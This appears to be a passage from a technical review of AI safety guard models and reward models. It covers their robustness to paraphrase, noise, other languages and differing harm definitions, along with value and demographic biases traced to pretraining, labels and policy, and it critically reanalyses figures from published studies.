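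LLaDA-Guard's training data could also explain part of its advantage. About 71% of its examples come from Aegis 2.0, an Nvidia dataset, and the rest from WildGuard's data. The two guards that relied little on refusal wording in Feng and colleagues' tests were also trained on Aegis 2.0 or data derived from it. Aegis 2.0's developers had added 5,200 safe responses that do more than refuse, for example by explaining the risks or offering other help.

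The classifier may resist the effects of position because its backbone, LLaDA, can use the words on both sides of a phrase wherever the phrase appears. The objective may also contribute, because the score adds up evidence from the whole text instead of collecting it at one final token. Training LLaDA to predict a verdict token on the same 40,000 examples, then repeating the filler experiment, would show how much of the resistance remains without class-conditional scoring.

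## Changed inputs and unfamiliar data

A guard model is robust if its labels stay stable and correct when its input changes. Stability alone is not enough, because a model that labels every text safe is perfectly stable.

Four kinds of change matter most in practice. The wording can change while the meaning stays the same. The text can be in another language, or come from a new source, such as a chatbot whose responses were not in the training data. The deployer can also adopt a different policy, which may change the correct label. A guard can handle one of these changes well and another badly. WildGuard, for example, classifies responses from many chatbots fairly well, but its F1 on one set of toxic prompts is 93.9 in English and 17.3 in Arabic. People who want to get past a guard also search for wordings that it misclassifies, but most of the tests below use ordinary variation.

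### Missing and random words

*Generative or Discriminative?* compares five kinds of classifier on nine public datasets, including film reviews, news and hate speech. All the classifiers start from random weights, without pretraining.

The causal classifier in this study has no added classification head and is trained on texts that begin with their label. Like Li and colleagues' class-conditional models, it picks the label that makes a text most likely. A variant puts the label at the end and predicts it in one pass, which is closer to generating a verdict as text.

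The other three classifiers have no causal mask. The encoder has an ordinary classification head. The masked classifier predicts a hidden word after "The label is", and the diffusion classifier does the same but is trained on texts with varying numbers of hidden words.

Among single-layer models, only the encoder kept improving as the training data grew. With 12 layers, the causal and diffusion classifiers beat the encoder when there were few examples, and the masked classifier had the highest F1 when trained on all the data. On film reviews sorted into five grades, the encoder was well calibrated with any amount of training data, but the masked classifier needed a lot of it.

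To measure resistance to noise, the study removes a growing share of the tokens, or replaces them with random ones, until F1 falls 10% below its peak. The table gives the average share at which this happens for the 12-layer classifiers, so higher is better.

| Classifier | Tokens removed | Tokens replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 54.4% | 35.6% |
| Encoder with a head | 51.1% | 32.2% |
| Causal, label at the end | 46.7% | 22.2% |
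| Causal, label at the start | 37.8% | 28.9% |
| Masked | 34.4% | 31.1% |

Small gaps in this table mean little. All the averages are multiples of about 1.1, which is what averaging over nine datasets, with noise levels in steps of ten points, would produce. The gap between 32.2% and 31.1% is then equivalent to one ten-point step on one dataset.

The two causal classifiers have the same network and training data and differ only in where the label goes. The one with the label at the end tolerated more missing tokens than the other but fewer random ones, and the six-layer versions differed in the same way. *Generative or Discriminative?* attributes the lower tolerance for random tokens to their corrupting the context from which the model predicts a final label. Moving the label changes the training objective as well as the readout, so the comparison does not separate their effects.

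The encoder and the masked classifier also use the same kind of network but produce the label differently. With 12 layers, the encoder tolerated far more missing tokens than the masked classifier, but with six layers its advantage was only about one point, so the advantage may not be general.

Li and colleagues found that putting the label first protects a classifier from relying on shortcuts. In this study, a label-first classifier was less robust to noise than an encoder. These findings are compatible because a shortcut is a misleading but intact feature, while noise destroys features at random. Random tokens also don't simulate rewording well, since rewording changes many words but keeps the meaning.

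### Small edits and paraphrases

Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, tested four commercial moderation services: OpenAI's Moderation API, Clarifai, and Google's Perspective and Cloud Natural Language. Most labels stayed the same when they translated a sentence of each online comment into German and back. But after GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrased the comments, three of the four services classified as safe most of the comments they had previously flagged. OpenAI's service still flagged only 35% of the Reddit comments it had flagged before.

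Some of the changed labels were correct because the paraphrase had removed the harm. Achara and Chhabra checked 300 paraphrases of harmful comments by hand and found that 16 of 100 Reddit comments and 19 of 200 Wikipedia comments had become harmless. That is too few to explain most of the changed labels. The paraphrases may still have been milder than the originals, which matters for services that partly measure tone. Because the services are closed, the test cannot link the problem to a particular design.

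In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) ran a similar test on open guard models that write their verdicts. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote responses, paraphrased them and discarded paraphrases whose meaning had changed. The table gives the share of responses for which at least one paraphrase reversed the guard's verdict, grouped by the probability of "safe" that the guard gave to the original.

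| Guard | Confidently unsafe (up to 0.25) | Ambiguous | Confidently safe (0.75 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian, 8 billion | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian, 2 billion | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma, 2 billion | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

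The high rates for confident "unsafe" verdicts probably rest on few responses. Rates such as 50%, 60% and 75% can come from a handful of responses, whereas a rate of 0.06% requires at least 1,500. The measured rate also rises with the number of paraphrases. If each of ten paraphrases had an independent 5% chance of reversing the verdict, about 40% of responses would count as unstable.

A reversal also doesn't show which verdict was wrong, because nobody labeled these responses. If a guard wrongly flags a harmless response but passes a paraphrase of it, the second verdict is the correct one. Some pairs in the study also differ slightly in meaning. In one example, a guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41. The second sentence contains the word "unsafe", which by itself makes several guards more likely to choose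 that label.

### Training for consistent verdicts

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to give all paraphrases of a response the same score, without any human labels. Using the average of the guard's own scores as the target, the obvious choice, made the guards more likely to call everything safe. The averaged target nearly eliminated reversals but lowered accuracy on BeaverTails, a set of responses with human labels.

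Their alternative depends on how the scores are distributed. Suppose a guard gives five paraphrases safety scores of 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.95. The average is 0.55, which would make the response safe because of two outliers. Pinneri and Louizos convert the scores to log-odds and compute

skewness = (Q1 + Q3 − 2 × median) / (Q3 − Q1)

where Q1 and Q3 are the values a quarter and three quarters of the way up. Here the skewness is about 0.6, so a few scores lie well above the rest. In such cases the target is the lower quartile, 0.3. If the outliers lie below the rest, the target is the upper quartile, and if the scores are roughly symmetric, it is slightly below the median.

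With this target, the larger Llama Guard 3's accuracy on BeaverTails rose from 72.5% to 74.5%, and its average reversal rate fell from 44.5% to 24.7%. That average weights the three groups in the table equally, regardless of how many responses each contains.

Pinneri and Louizos conclude that the gains carry over to paraphrases in styles absent from training, such as legal language and pirate talk, but this depends on the weighting. For Llama Guard 3, training reduced the reversal rate for confident "unsafe" verdicts from 58.3% to 37.0% but raised the rate for confident "safe" verdicts from 6.5% to 10.0%. For Granite Guardian, it raised the rate for confident "safe" verdicts from 18.9% to 26.9%. If most responses are again in the "safe" group, training increased the total number of reversals in these styles.

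### Rewording with the backbone held fixed

All six of these guards write their verdicts, so they cannot show whether a classification head would be steadier. The closest evidence comes from reward models. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compares several ways of getting a reward from the same initial language models. One is a head on the hidden state of the complete response. Another gets the score from a judgment that the model generates. An implicit reward model has neither, and instead measures how much more likely the response is under the trained model than under a reference model:

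reward = β × ln[p(response | prompt) / p_ref(response | prompt)]

Here β is a constant that sets the scale. This reward is a sum over the tokens of the response, so it depends on the hidden state at every token, not just the final one.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* found that the head and the generated judgment both held up better than the implicit reward when responses were reworded, and it describes their results as analogous. For rewording, the choice between a head and a written verdict seems to matter less than whether the score comes from the final state or from the probability of each word in the response. This evidence is indirect because the paper compares each design with the implicit reward but doesn't compare the two directly. The paper also studies preferences rather than harm.

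LLaDA-Guard's score is also a sum over words, but it compares the same words under two labels, so much of the effect of an unusual phrase should cancel out.

### Responses from other chatbots

Liu and colleagues tested nine guards on ten chatbots' responses to jailbreak prompts and calculated results separately for each chatbot. The table gives the range for five of the guards.

| Guard | F1, lowest to highest | ECE, lowest to highest |
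|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 44.4 to 74.6 | 10.5% to 49.4% |
| Aegis, defensive version | 31.2 to 89.3 | 22.2% to 40.8% |
| MD-Judge | 55.6 to 92.6 | 14.4% to 26.2% |
| WildGuard | 80.0 to 94.5 | 9.2% to 37.3% |
| HarmBench-Mistral | 80.0 to 100 | 3.0% to 30.1% |

Liu and colleagues suggest that guards do worse if their training responses come from a single model. The Aegis guards were trained on responses from Mistral, and Llama Guard was trained on responses from Meta's own models. WildGuard and the HarmBench guards were trained on responses from a wider mix of models.

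This explanation cannot account for the whole spread. Eight of the nine guards had their lowest F1 on responses from Llama 2, including the original Llama Guard, to which that family's responses should be most familiar. Llama 2 probably refused more often than the other chatbots. If so, few of its responses were harmful, which would lower F1 even with the same error rates.

Without Llama 2, the ranges narrow to 60.3–89.3 for the Aegis guard and 81.6–94.5 for WildGuard. These results still fit the suggestion about varied training data. The HarmBench guards had an additional advantage because their developers had used this dataset for validation during training.

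The original Llama Guard also had its lowest ECE on responses from Llama 2. This too suggests that most of these responses were refusals, since a guard can classify nearly all refusals correctly with high confidence.

A chatbot's accuracy as a judge also depends on which model wrote the response. Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026), in *SalamahBench*, asked three Arabic chatbots to sort responses into refusals and safe, controversial and unsafe answers. One of them, Fanar 2, correctly sorted 65.6% of the responses from another, Karnak 1, but only 38.3% of its own.

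### Other languages

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares guards on translated versions of the same set of responses. The table gives F1, with Qwen3Guard in strict mode.

| Guard | Backbone | English | Chinese | Spanish | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, 8 billion | Qwen3 | 78.4 | 76.6 | 77.3 | 77.2 |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion | Qwen2.5 | 77.7 | 70.4 | 71.8 | 77.2 |
| NemoGuard, 8 billion | Llama 3 | 76.9 | 69.0 | 72.0 | 63.6 |
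| WildGuard, 7 billion | Mistral | 74.5 | 70.8 | 71.7 | 44.4 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | Llama 3 | 69.7 | 62.8 | 67.2 | 62.6 |
| Llama Guard 4, 12 billion | Llama 4 | 66.4 | 56.0 | 55.3 | 46.8 |

All of these guards generate their verdicts as text, so the readout cannot explain why WildGuard loses 30 points in Arabic and PolyGuard loses less than one. The cause must be the backbone or the training data, but the comparison doesn't separate them, because PolyGuard's developers used a different backbone and also translated WildGuard's data into other languages, for a total of 17. The responses in this table come from the developers' own test set, which may favour PolyGuard. The backbone alone doesn't determine the size of the loss, since NemoGuard and Llama Guard 3 both build on Llama 3, but NemoGuard loses 13 points in Arabic and Llama Guard 3 only 7.

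The gaps are wider on RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts in many languages. NemoGuard's F1 is 95.4 in English and 21.1 in Arabic. Llama Guard 3 has a much smaller gap, with scores of 50.0 and 46.6, but only because it does badly in both languages.

Qwen3Guard's two modes show that part of such a loss can come from the threshold. In strict mode, which counts controversial texts as unsafe, the 8-billion-parameter model scores 92.1 in English and 88.4 in Arabic. In loose mode, the same outputs score 74.8 and 43.5. The model evidently recognizes most of the toxic Arabic prompts but labels many of them "controversial" instead of "unsafe". A guard with two labels might similarly give toxic prompts lower scores in Arabic than in English, and a lower threshold for Arabic could then recover some of the missed prompts. The F1 scores for WildGuard and NemoGuard don't show whether this would work.

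Many people also mix languages within a message. *PolyGuard* (2025) reports that this considerably lowered the performance of every guard except Llama Guard 3 on a set of harmful prompts. On another dataset, the guards did better on mixed text than on fully translated text, but worse than on English. The parts that remain in English may help because they are more familiar to the guards.

### Arabic responses and dialects

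Abdelnasser and colleagues tested guards on untranslated Arabic text. Two experts labeled 1,440 responses from three Arabic chatbots, and a third expert settled disagreements. The experts judged 610 responses unsafe.

| Guard | Accuracy | Harmful responses caught | Safe responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, strict | 84.7% | 89.0% | 18% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 65.3% | 23.4% | 4% |
| PolyGuard | 59.0% | 6.7% | 3% |

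The last column can be calculated from the other figures. A guard that called everything safe would be 57.6% accurate, and PolyGuard did barely better.

PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard both had an F1 of 77.2 on the translated Arabic responses. On these original Arabic responses, their F1 scores work out to about 12 for PolyGuard and about 83 for Qwen3Guard. A good score on translations is therefore weak evidence that a guard can handle what people and chatbots write in that language. PolyGuard's score is so low that an error in the test setup is also possible.

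At least one guard had flagged about half of the sampled responses, although flagged responses were rare overall. This oversampling makes every guard appear to catch a larger share of harm than it does, but it should not change how the guards rank.

SalamahBench also has 8,270 harmful prompts, each written in Modern Standard Arabic (the formal written variety) and in five regional varieties. The prompts are of little use for testing how well guards handle dialect, because the chatbots answered almost entirely in the standard variety, with only 22 of the 1,440 labeled responses in a regional one. Abdelnasser and colleagues therefore say that how robust guards are to dialect in responses has not been studied.

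How safe a chatbot appears on the benchmark depends on the choice of guard. When the prompts to Qwen 3.8 were in Moroccan instead of standard Arabic, the share of responses that Llama Guard 4 flagged as unsafe rose from 0.3% to 3.0%, while the share flagged by PolyGuard fell from 1.0% to 0.5%. Karnak 1 ranked as the least safe of the three Arabic chatbots under Qwen3Guard but the safest under PolyGuard.

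### Different definitions of harm

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 guards on 79,331 English texts from four datasets. Llama Guard 4 caught only 33.3% of the texts labeled unsafe, and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b caught 24.9%. Both have done much better on other tests. Llama Guard 4 has an F1 of 97.2 on HarmBench's prompts in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, and gpt-oss-safeguard reached 94.1 in Shieldstral's test of narrow written policies.

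The results by dataset show where the harmful texts went undetected:

| Dataset | Unsafe texts | Qwen3Guard-Gen, 4 billion | Llama Guard 4 | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 103 | 100% | 92.2% | 80.6% |
| StrongREJECT | 154 | 54.5% | 92.9% | 83.1% |
| BeaverTails | 11,553 | 94.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 31,583 | 80.1% | 22.0% | 20.2% |

RealToxicityPrompts supplies 73% of the unsafe texts, so it dominates the overall result. It consists of sentences from the web, and its labels come from Google's Perspective service, not from people. Harsh and colleagues count a text as unsafe if any of seven scores, including one for profanity, exceeds 0.5. Llama Guard 4 follows a list of hazards that includes violent crime and weapons but not swearing. It caught 81% of the violent texts but only 12% of the profane ones. PoliteGuard, a small encoder that detects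 impoliteness, caught 83% of the profane texts and 40% of the violent ones.

Much of the apparent failure therefore reflects a different definition of harm. Without RealToxicityPrompts, Llama Guard 4 would have caught about 64% of the unsafe texts, gpt-oss-safeguard 37% and Qwen3Guard 94%. The first two would still be far behind Qwen3Guard, so the definition explains only part of their low scores.

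Raising the toxicity threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 does little to close the gap. Llama Guard 4's overall recall rises from 33% to 50%, but mainly because fewer of the unsafe texts then come from RealToxicityPrompts. On that dataset alone, its recall rises only from 22% to about 29%.

The remaining gap is hard to interpret. BeaverTails' labels describe responses, but Harsh and colleagues state that they tested only prompts, so some labels may not match the text that the guards classified. A difference in built-in policy is a less convincing explanation for gpt-oss-safeguard, because Harsh and colleagues gave it written policies for their own categories, though those policies may still have separated harmful from harmless text differently than Perspective does. In SalamahBench, the experts followed the same list of hazards as Llama Guard 4, yet the guard missed three quarters of the harmful Arabic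 responses. Unsuitable labels therefore don't fully explain why Llama Guard 4 flags so little text.

Qwen3Guard's first place also depends on counting the texts it labels controversial as unsafe. If they counted as safe, its recall would fall from 84.0% to 46.8% and it would rank tenth, although its precision would rise from 68.8% to 89.1%. Harsh and colleagues rank the guards by recall because they consider missed harm worse than false alarms. A guard that flagged everything would rank first by recall, and its F1 of 70.7 would be higher than that of eight of the 14 guards.

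The benchmark includes all three designs, but it cannot isolate the effect of the readout. Its one causal model with a classification head, DuoGuard, has half a billion parameters and an F1 of 69.3, far above the 46.8 of Llama Guard 4 and the 38.0 of gpt-oss-safeguard. But DuoGuard also has a different backbone and different training data from either, and its categories may suit these labels better. To test how well each design follows a change of policy, someone would have to train one model with a classification head and another that writes its verdict, using the same backbone and policies, then give both a policy that neither has seen.

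## Biases carried over from pretraining

A classifier inherits a bias if its backbone causes a difference in its scores. To show this, researchers have to change the backbone while keeping the data and training the same. Any difference beyond the chance variation between training runs then comes from the backbone.

The clearest evidence comes from reward models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares reward models built on Llama with others built on Google's Gemma. The two groups rank words about personal achievement and words about relationships differently, and part of this difference remains when both are trained on the same data.

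### Scoring every word as an answer

In 2025, Christian and several of the same colleagues used a method called exhaustive token search, which tests a reward model on single tokens, the shortest responses it can score. They take a prompt such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and score every token in the vocabulary as the answer, with a separate pass through the model for each one. The search is certain to find the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring one-token answers, which a sample of generated answers could miss.

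In an earlier study, a Gemma-based reward model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", while a Llama-based model from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, favored variants of "Freedom". Across ten reward models, the choice of base model accounted for 27% of the variance in how much the models' token rankings differed.

In their 2026 study, Christian and colleagues tested this pattern with word lists from psychology. One list covers agency, or individual goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"), and communion, or relationships ("love", "family", "friendship"). They used the same ten models, all from RewardBench, a public ranking of reward models. Six are based on Llama 3 and four on Gemma 2.

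They also wrote 54 versions of the prompt by varying the adjective, the time phrase and the request for a single word. They asked for the greatest or best thing in half of the prompts and the worst in the other half. For these prompts they scored only words from the lists, because searching the whole vocabulary with every prompt would have taken too much computation. The number of words they scored is unclear, since the main text mentions 263 agency and communion words and the appendix mentions 162 nouns.

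When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When it asked for the worst thing, both differences reversed. The reversal is evidence against the explanation that Llama-based models simply gave high scores to words like "freedom" because those words are common or fit the format, since they would then have ranked them higher for both questions.

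The effect size (Cohen's d) was 0.40 to 0.43, so the group averages differ by about 0.4 standard deviations. If both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, they overlap a lot, and a random result from the group with the higher average is higher than one from the other group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

Llama-based models favor agency only relative to Gemma-based models, and even they rank communion words higher overall. In a search over all tokens that the models share, the ten best answers for Llama-based models included an average of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, compared with 5 communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models.

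A second word list covers authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. When prompted for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed when the models were prompted for the worst thing. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the difference went the same way with both prompts, so it may reflect something other than values, such as how familiar the words are.

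Comparing these ten models does not isolate the effect of the backbone, because the models also differ in size and their developers used different data and training methods. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while no Llama-based model has more than 8 billion.

### The same split in the base models

If the reward models inherited these preferences, their base models should have them too. Christian and colleagues measured the probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B give to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the same prompts. Llama ranked agency nouns higher as the best thing, Gemma ranked communion nouns higher, and the pattern again reversed for the worst thing. This difference appeared in both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions, so it starts in pretraining.

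They then compared the two base models by treating the difference between them as a reward. When developers train a chatbot with a reward model, they usually penalize it for moving away from its original probabilities. The ideal result of this training is

p_new(y | x) = p_old(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where x is the prompt, y the answer, r the reward and β the strength of the penalty. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives the same log ratio as in the implicit reward models tested on rewording, β × ln[p_new(y | x) / p_old(y | x)], plus a term that is the same for every answer and so does not affect the ranking. Nothing in this calculation requires that anyone actually trained one model from the other. Christian and colleagues could therefore ask which reward would turn Gemma into Llama.

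The raw log ratio has a practical problem, because it can be huge for tokens that neither model would ever write. They therefore weighted it by the average of the two probabilities:

score = ½ × (p_Gemma + p_Llama) × ln(p_Llama / p_Gemma)

Here is how this works with invented probabilities:

| Answer | Gemma | Llama | Log ratio | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Love | 0.60 | 0.10 | −1.79 | −0.63 |
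| Freedom | 0.05 | 0.40 | 2.08 | 0.47 |
| A stray symbol | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁷ | 11.5 | 0.0000006 |

The raw ratio would rank the stray symbol first among answers more likely from Llama than from Gemma, but the weighting makes the symbol's score negligible. To check the measure, Christian and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". The weighted score ranked those ten words highest.

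When Llama 3.2 3B was compared with Gemma 2 2B, "Freedom" scored highest among 85,517 tokens. "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting symbol for bold text. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 models with Gemma 2 models, and the gap mostly grew with model size. However, all 21 pairings use the same prompt, and the pattern is less consistent across the full list than at its two ends. For example, the sixth most Llama-like answer is "Friend", which is probably the start of "Friendship", although friendship belongs to communion.

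### Training on identical preferences

To isolate the backbone, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. Both got the same data and the same settings, with LoRA matrices of the same rank and two passes through the data. The training loss for each pair of responses was

loss = −ln σ(r(accepted) − r(rejected))

where σ is the sigmoid. If the accepted response scores 2 and the rejected one 1, the loss is 0.31. If the scores are the other way round, it is 1.31.

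The first training runs used Skywork, a set of about 77,000 preference pairs, with the models saved every 1,000 steps. At the first save, the Llama-based model ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based one did, and communion words lower. The gap narrowed over the first four saves, then stayed roughly constant for the remaining two thirds of training.

The two models' scores became more similar. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered them for "accuracy".

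A new classification head contains no learned preferences, so the difference must come from the hidden states it receives. The difference may last because few training pairs are likely to bear on whether love is better than freedom. Where the pairs give no guidance, the model's scores depend on how the backbone already represents the words. Christian and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they say interpretability research is still needed to show how the values carry over.

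More training data reduced the gap between Llama and Gemma. The researchers trained further models on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a second dataset, Unified Feedback, and concluded that mitigating the gap takes about 100,000 pairs or more. The choice of dataset had little effect.

But 100,000 pairs are not always enough to close the gap. A reward model based on Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one. Its gap to the Llama-based model did not narrow during training on Skywork, and the gap remained after 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback.

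The training experiments use a single prompt and one trained model for each combination of backbone and dataset, so they do not show how much the gap would vary with another random seed. But chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the difference between Llama and Gemma has the same direction in the base models, the ten public reward models and the newly trained ones.

Some reward models may keep more of their backbone's preferences. Christian and colleagues also examined a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model that another group had trained on more than 630,000 pairs, and the gap between the two was still large. Unlike ordinary reward models, these two keep the word-prediction layer, and their training includes a term that rewards them for still being able to generate text. Their hidden states must therefore retain the information needed to predict words, which probably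 includes the model's tendency to answer "freedom" or "love".

This comparison is confounded because the two models also differ from the others in training data and procedure. A fair test would train the same backbone on the same pairs with and without the extra term. The result may not apply to guard models that generate their verdicts as text. They also keep the word-prediction layer, but their training usually has no term that preserves the model's ability to generate other text.

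One-word answers are also unlike the responses that reward models normally score. The 2025 study found similar patterns when it searched for high-scoring answers of up to nine tokens, but those are still very short. The controlled experiments used only models with 2 or 3 billion parameters, though the public reward models, which have up to 27 billion, show the same split. Ranking "freedom" above "love" is harmless by itself. For a guard model, an inherited bias matters most if it makes the model treat some groups of people differently.

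### Groups that guards flag more often

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested three guard models and four filters on English sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers use such filters to remove harmful text from pretraining data. Two of the four are lists of forbidden words and two are classifiers. To find mentions of gender and origin, the researchers matched the text against lists from the database Wikidata and looked up the people named in the text.

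They calculated how often each system flagged each group, using only the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had flagged. These are the rates for the guards, with Qwen3Guard's controversial texts counted as unsafe:

| Sentence mentions | Llama Guard 3 | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| Transgender people | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |
| Men | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |
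| Women | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |
| Non-binary people | 18.9% | 23.8% | 52.9% |
| Western Europe | 6.5% | 26.9% | 37.9% |
| Central America | 95.9% | 65.9% | 98.7% |

All three guards flagged sentences about transgender people about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as sentences about cisgender people. The result for non-binary people is less certain because the rates in the paper's text, at least 30% for Llama Guard 3 and 43% for MD-Judge, are well above those in its table.

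The sentences about different groups also differ in content. One of the filters, a list of sexual words, flagged 48.5% of the sentences about cisgender people, 76.8% of those about transgender people and 99.3% of those about Central America. Much of the Central American text may be pornography or advertising for it, which a guard may flag for reasons unrelated to where the people come from. The list also catches harmless uses of its words, so it cannot show how much of the gap is justified. Choosing only sentences that a filter had already flagged makes the problem worse, since the filters treat the groups differently.

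Two students also read 500 of the sentences and decided whether to remove each one. They would have kept 91.3% of the text that the guards flagged. This figure is not the guards' error rate, because Stranisci and colleagues chose many of the sentences because the systems disagreed on them, and asked the students to weigh the harm of keeping a text against the harm of removing it. For example, one student wanted to keep an advertisement for call girls because sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented, but a guard with a policy against sexual content would be right to flag it.

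Achara and Chhabra, who tested four commercial moderation services with paraphrases, also measured how evenly the services treat groups. They used online comments that mention one gender, ethnicity, disability or sexual orientation, and calculated the demographic parity gap:

gap = |share flagged, minority − share flagged, majority|

For OpenAI's service, the gap was 13.2 percentage points for sexual orientation, 7.4 for gender, 5.1 for ethnicity and 3.3 for disability. All four services had large gaps for sexual orientation. When comments mentioned both a gender and an ethnicity, OpenAI's gap for ethnicity roughly doubled to 10.4 points, so testing one characteristic at a time can understate the gaps.

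Google's Cloud Natural Language had the smallest gaps, but it also flagged far more comments than the other services, and a service that flagged everything would have no gap. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 reduced the gaps for Google's other service, Perspective, but increased them for Cloud Natural Language.

The parity gap does not account for which comments are actually toxic. If people insult gay people more often than straight people in these comments, even a perfect classifier will have a gap. Achara and Chhabra partly addressed this by also comparing only comments that portray the group negatively, though such comments are not necessarily toxic. OpenAI's service again had larger gaps than the others in this comparison.

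*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) gives clearer evidence of false alarms. Among texts about gay people, Perspective correctly flagged 87 as hate speech and wrongly flagged 508 others, a precision of 15%. One of the wrongly flagged texts begins "Gay people are awesome".

A still better method changes only the group named in a sentence. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) does this with hateful sentences and seven groups, using four general-purpose language models as classifiers. Hy4 flagged 10.5% of the sentences for some groups but missed them for others. The figure was 6.2% for DeepSeek, 2.2% for GLM and 0.9% for MiniMax. The content cannot explain these differences, because only the group changed. All four models had a balanced accuracy above 95% on this test, so a model can score well overall and still have such gaps.

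### Pretraining, labels and policy

None of these audits shows that the gaps come from pretraining. A guard may flag harmless sentences with the word "gay" because its backbone was trained on many web pages that use the word as an insult. It may also flag them because the people who labeled its fine-tuning data marked such sentences as toxic, or because its written policy lists sexual topics as content to flag.

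There is good evidence that labels can cause such gaps. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 study in which Sap and colleagues examined hate-speech datasets. Classifiers trained on this data were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. When the researchers told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators labeled fewer tweets in African American English offensive. Some of the bias therefore came from the labeling.

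Human preferences may pass a similar bias to reward models. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models agree with human preferences about 4% less often on texts in African American Language than on texts in White Mainstream English. The models also often give the African American Language texts lower scores. As with the guards, the gap alone does not show whether it comes from the preference data or the backbone.

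Guards also flag different things because their policies differ. Stranisci and colleagues counted how often the guards applied each rule to sentences that no filter had flagged. More than two thirds of Llama Guard 3's flags were for intellectual property or privacy, and three quarters of MD-Judge's were for "representation and toxicity". Of Qwen3Guard's flags, 23% were for politically sensitive topics and 20% for sexual content. If web pages often mention a group in sexual contexts, a rule against sexual content will affect that group more than others.

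Each source of bias requires a different experiment. To test the policy, a developer can edit the rules in the prompt of a guard that writes its verdicts, then score the same sentences again. To test the labels, the developer has to relabel the training data and retrain the guard. To test for bias inherited from pretraining, the developer has to train several backbones on the same labels and policy.

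The three guards in the Stranisci audit have Llama, Mistral and Qwen backbones, and all flag transgender people more often than cisgender people. The backbones may have learned the same associations from similar web pages, but similar labels or the sexual content of the sentences would produce the same pattern. The shared pattern therefore neither supports nor rules out a bias inherited from pretraining.

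### Fourteen backbones with the same labels

Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Your fairness may vary*, put classification heads on 14 pretrained models with 12 to 400 million parameters and fine-tuned them on the same two labeled datasets of toxic comments. All of the models except GPT-2 are encoders.

The study measured fairness with equalized odds, comparing comments that mention a topic such as religion with comments that do not. This measure is the larger of two differences between the groups, the difference in recall and the difference in false positive rate. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of toxic comments about religion and 85% of the others, and wrongly flags 15% of harmless comments about religion and 5% of the others. The measure is then 0.10. Unlike the demographic parity gap, it is zero for a perfect classifier even if one group has a higher share of toxic comments.

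The backbones had similar accuracy, but their fairness differed by up to 0.10 on Jigsaw, a large set of comments on news articles, and by up to 0.15 on HateXplain, a smaller set of social media posts. At first sight, these differences seem to be carried over from pretraining.

However, changing only the random seed, which determines the head's starting weights and the order of the training examples, had a similar effect. It changed fairness by up to 0.05 on Jigsaw, and by 0.15 or more for several models on HateXplain. With DeBERTa-large, the measure for religion ranged from 0.11 to 0.30, while balanced accuracy stayed between 0.79 and 0.80. The differences between backbones on HateXplain were therefore no larger than chance could produce. A backbone effect is more plausible on Jigsaw, but results from 14 models will usually vary more than results from a few runs of one model, even if the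 backbones are equally fair.

Larger models were only slightly fairer. The correlation between size and the fairness measure was −0.36 on Jigsaw and −0.19 on HateXplain. Even a clear difference between these backbones could not be traced to any one cause, because they differ in pretraining data, design, size and training objective.

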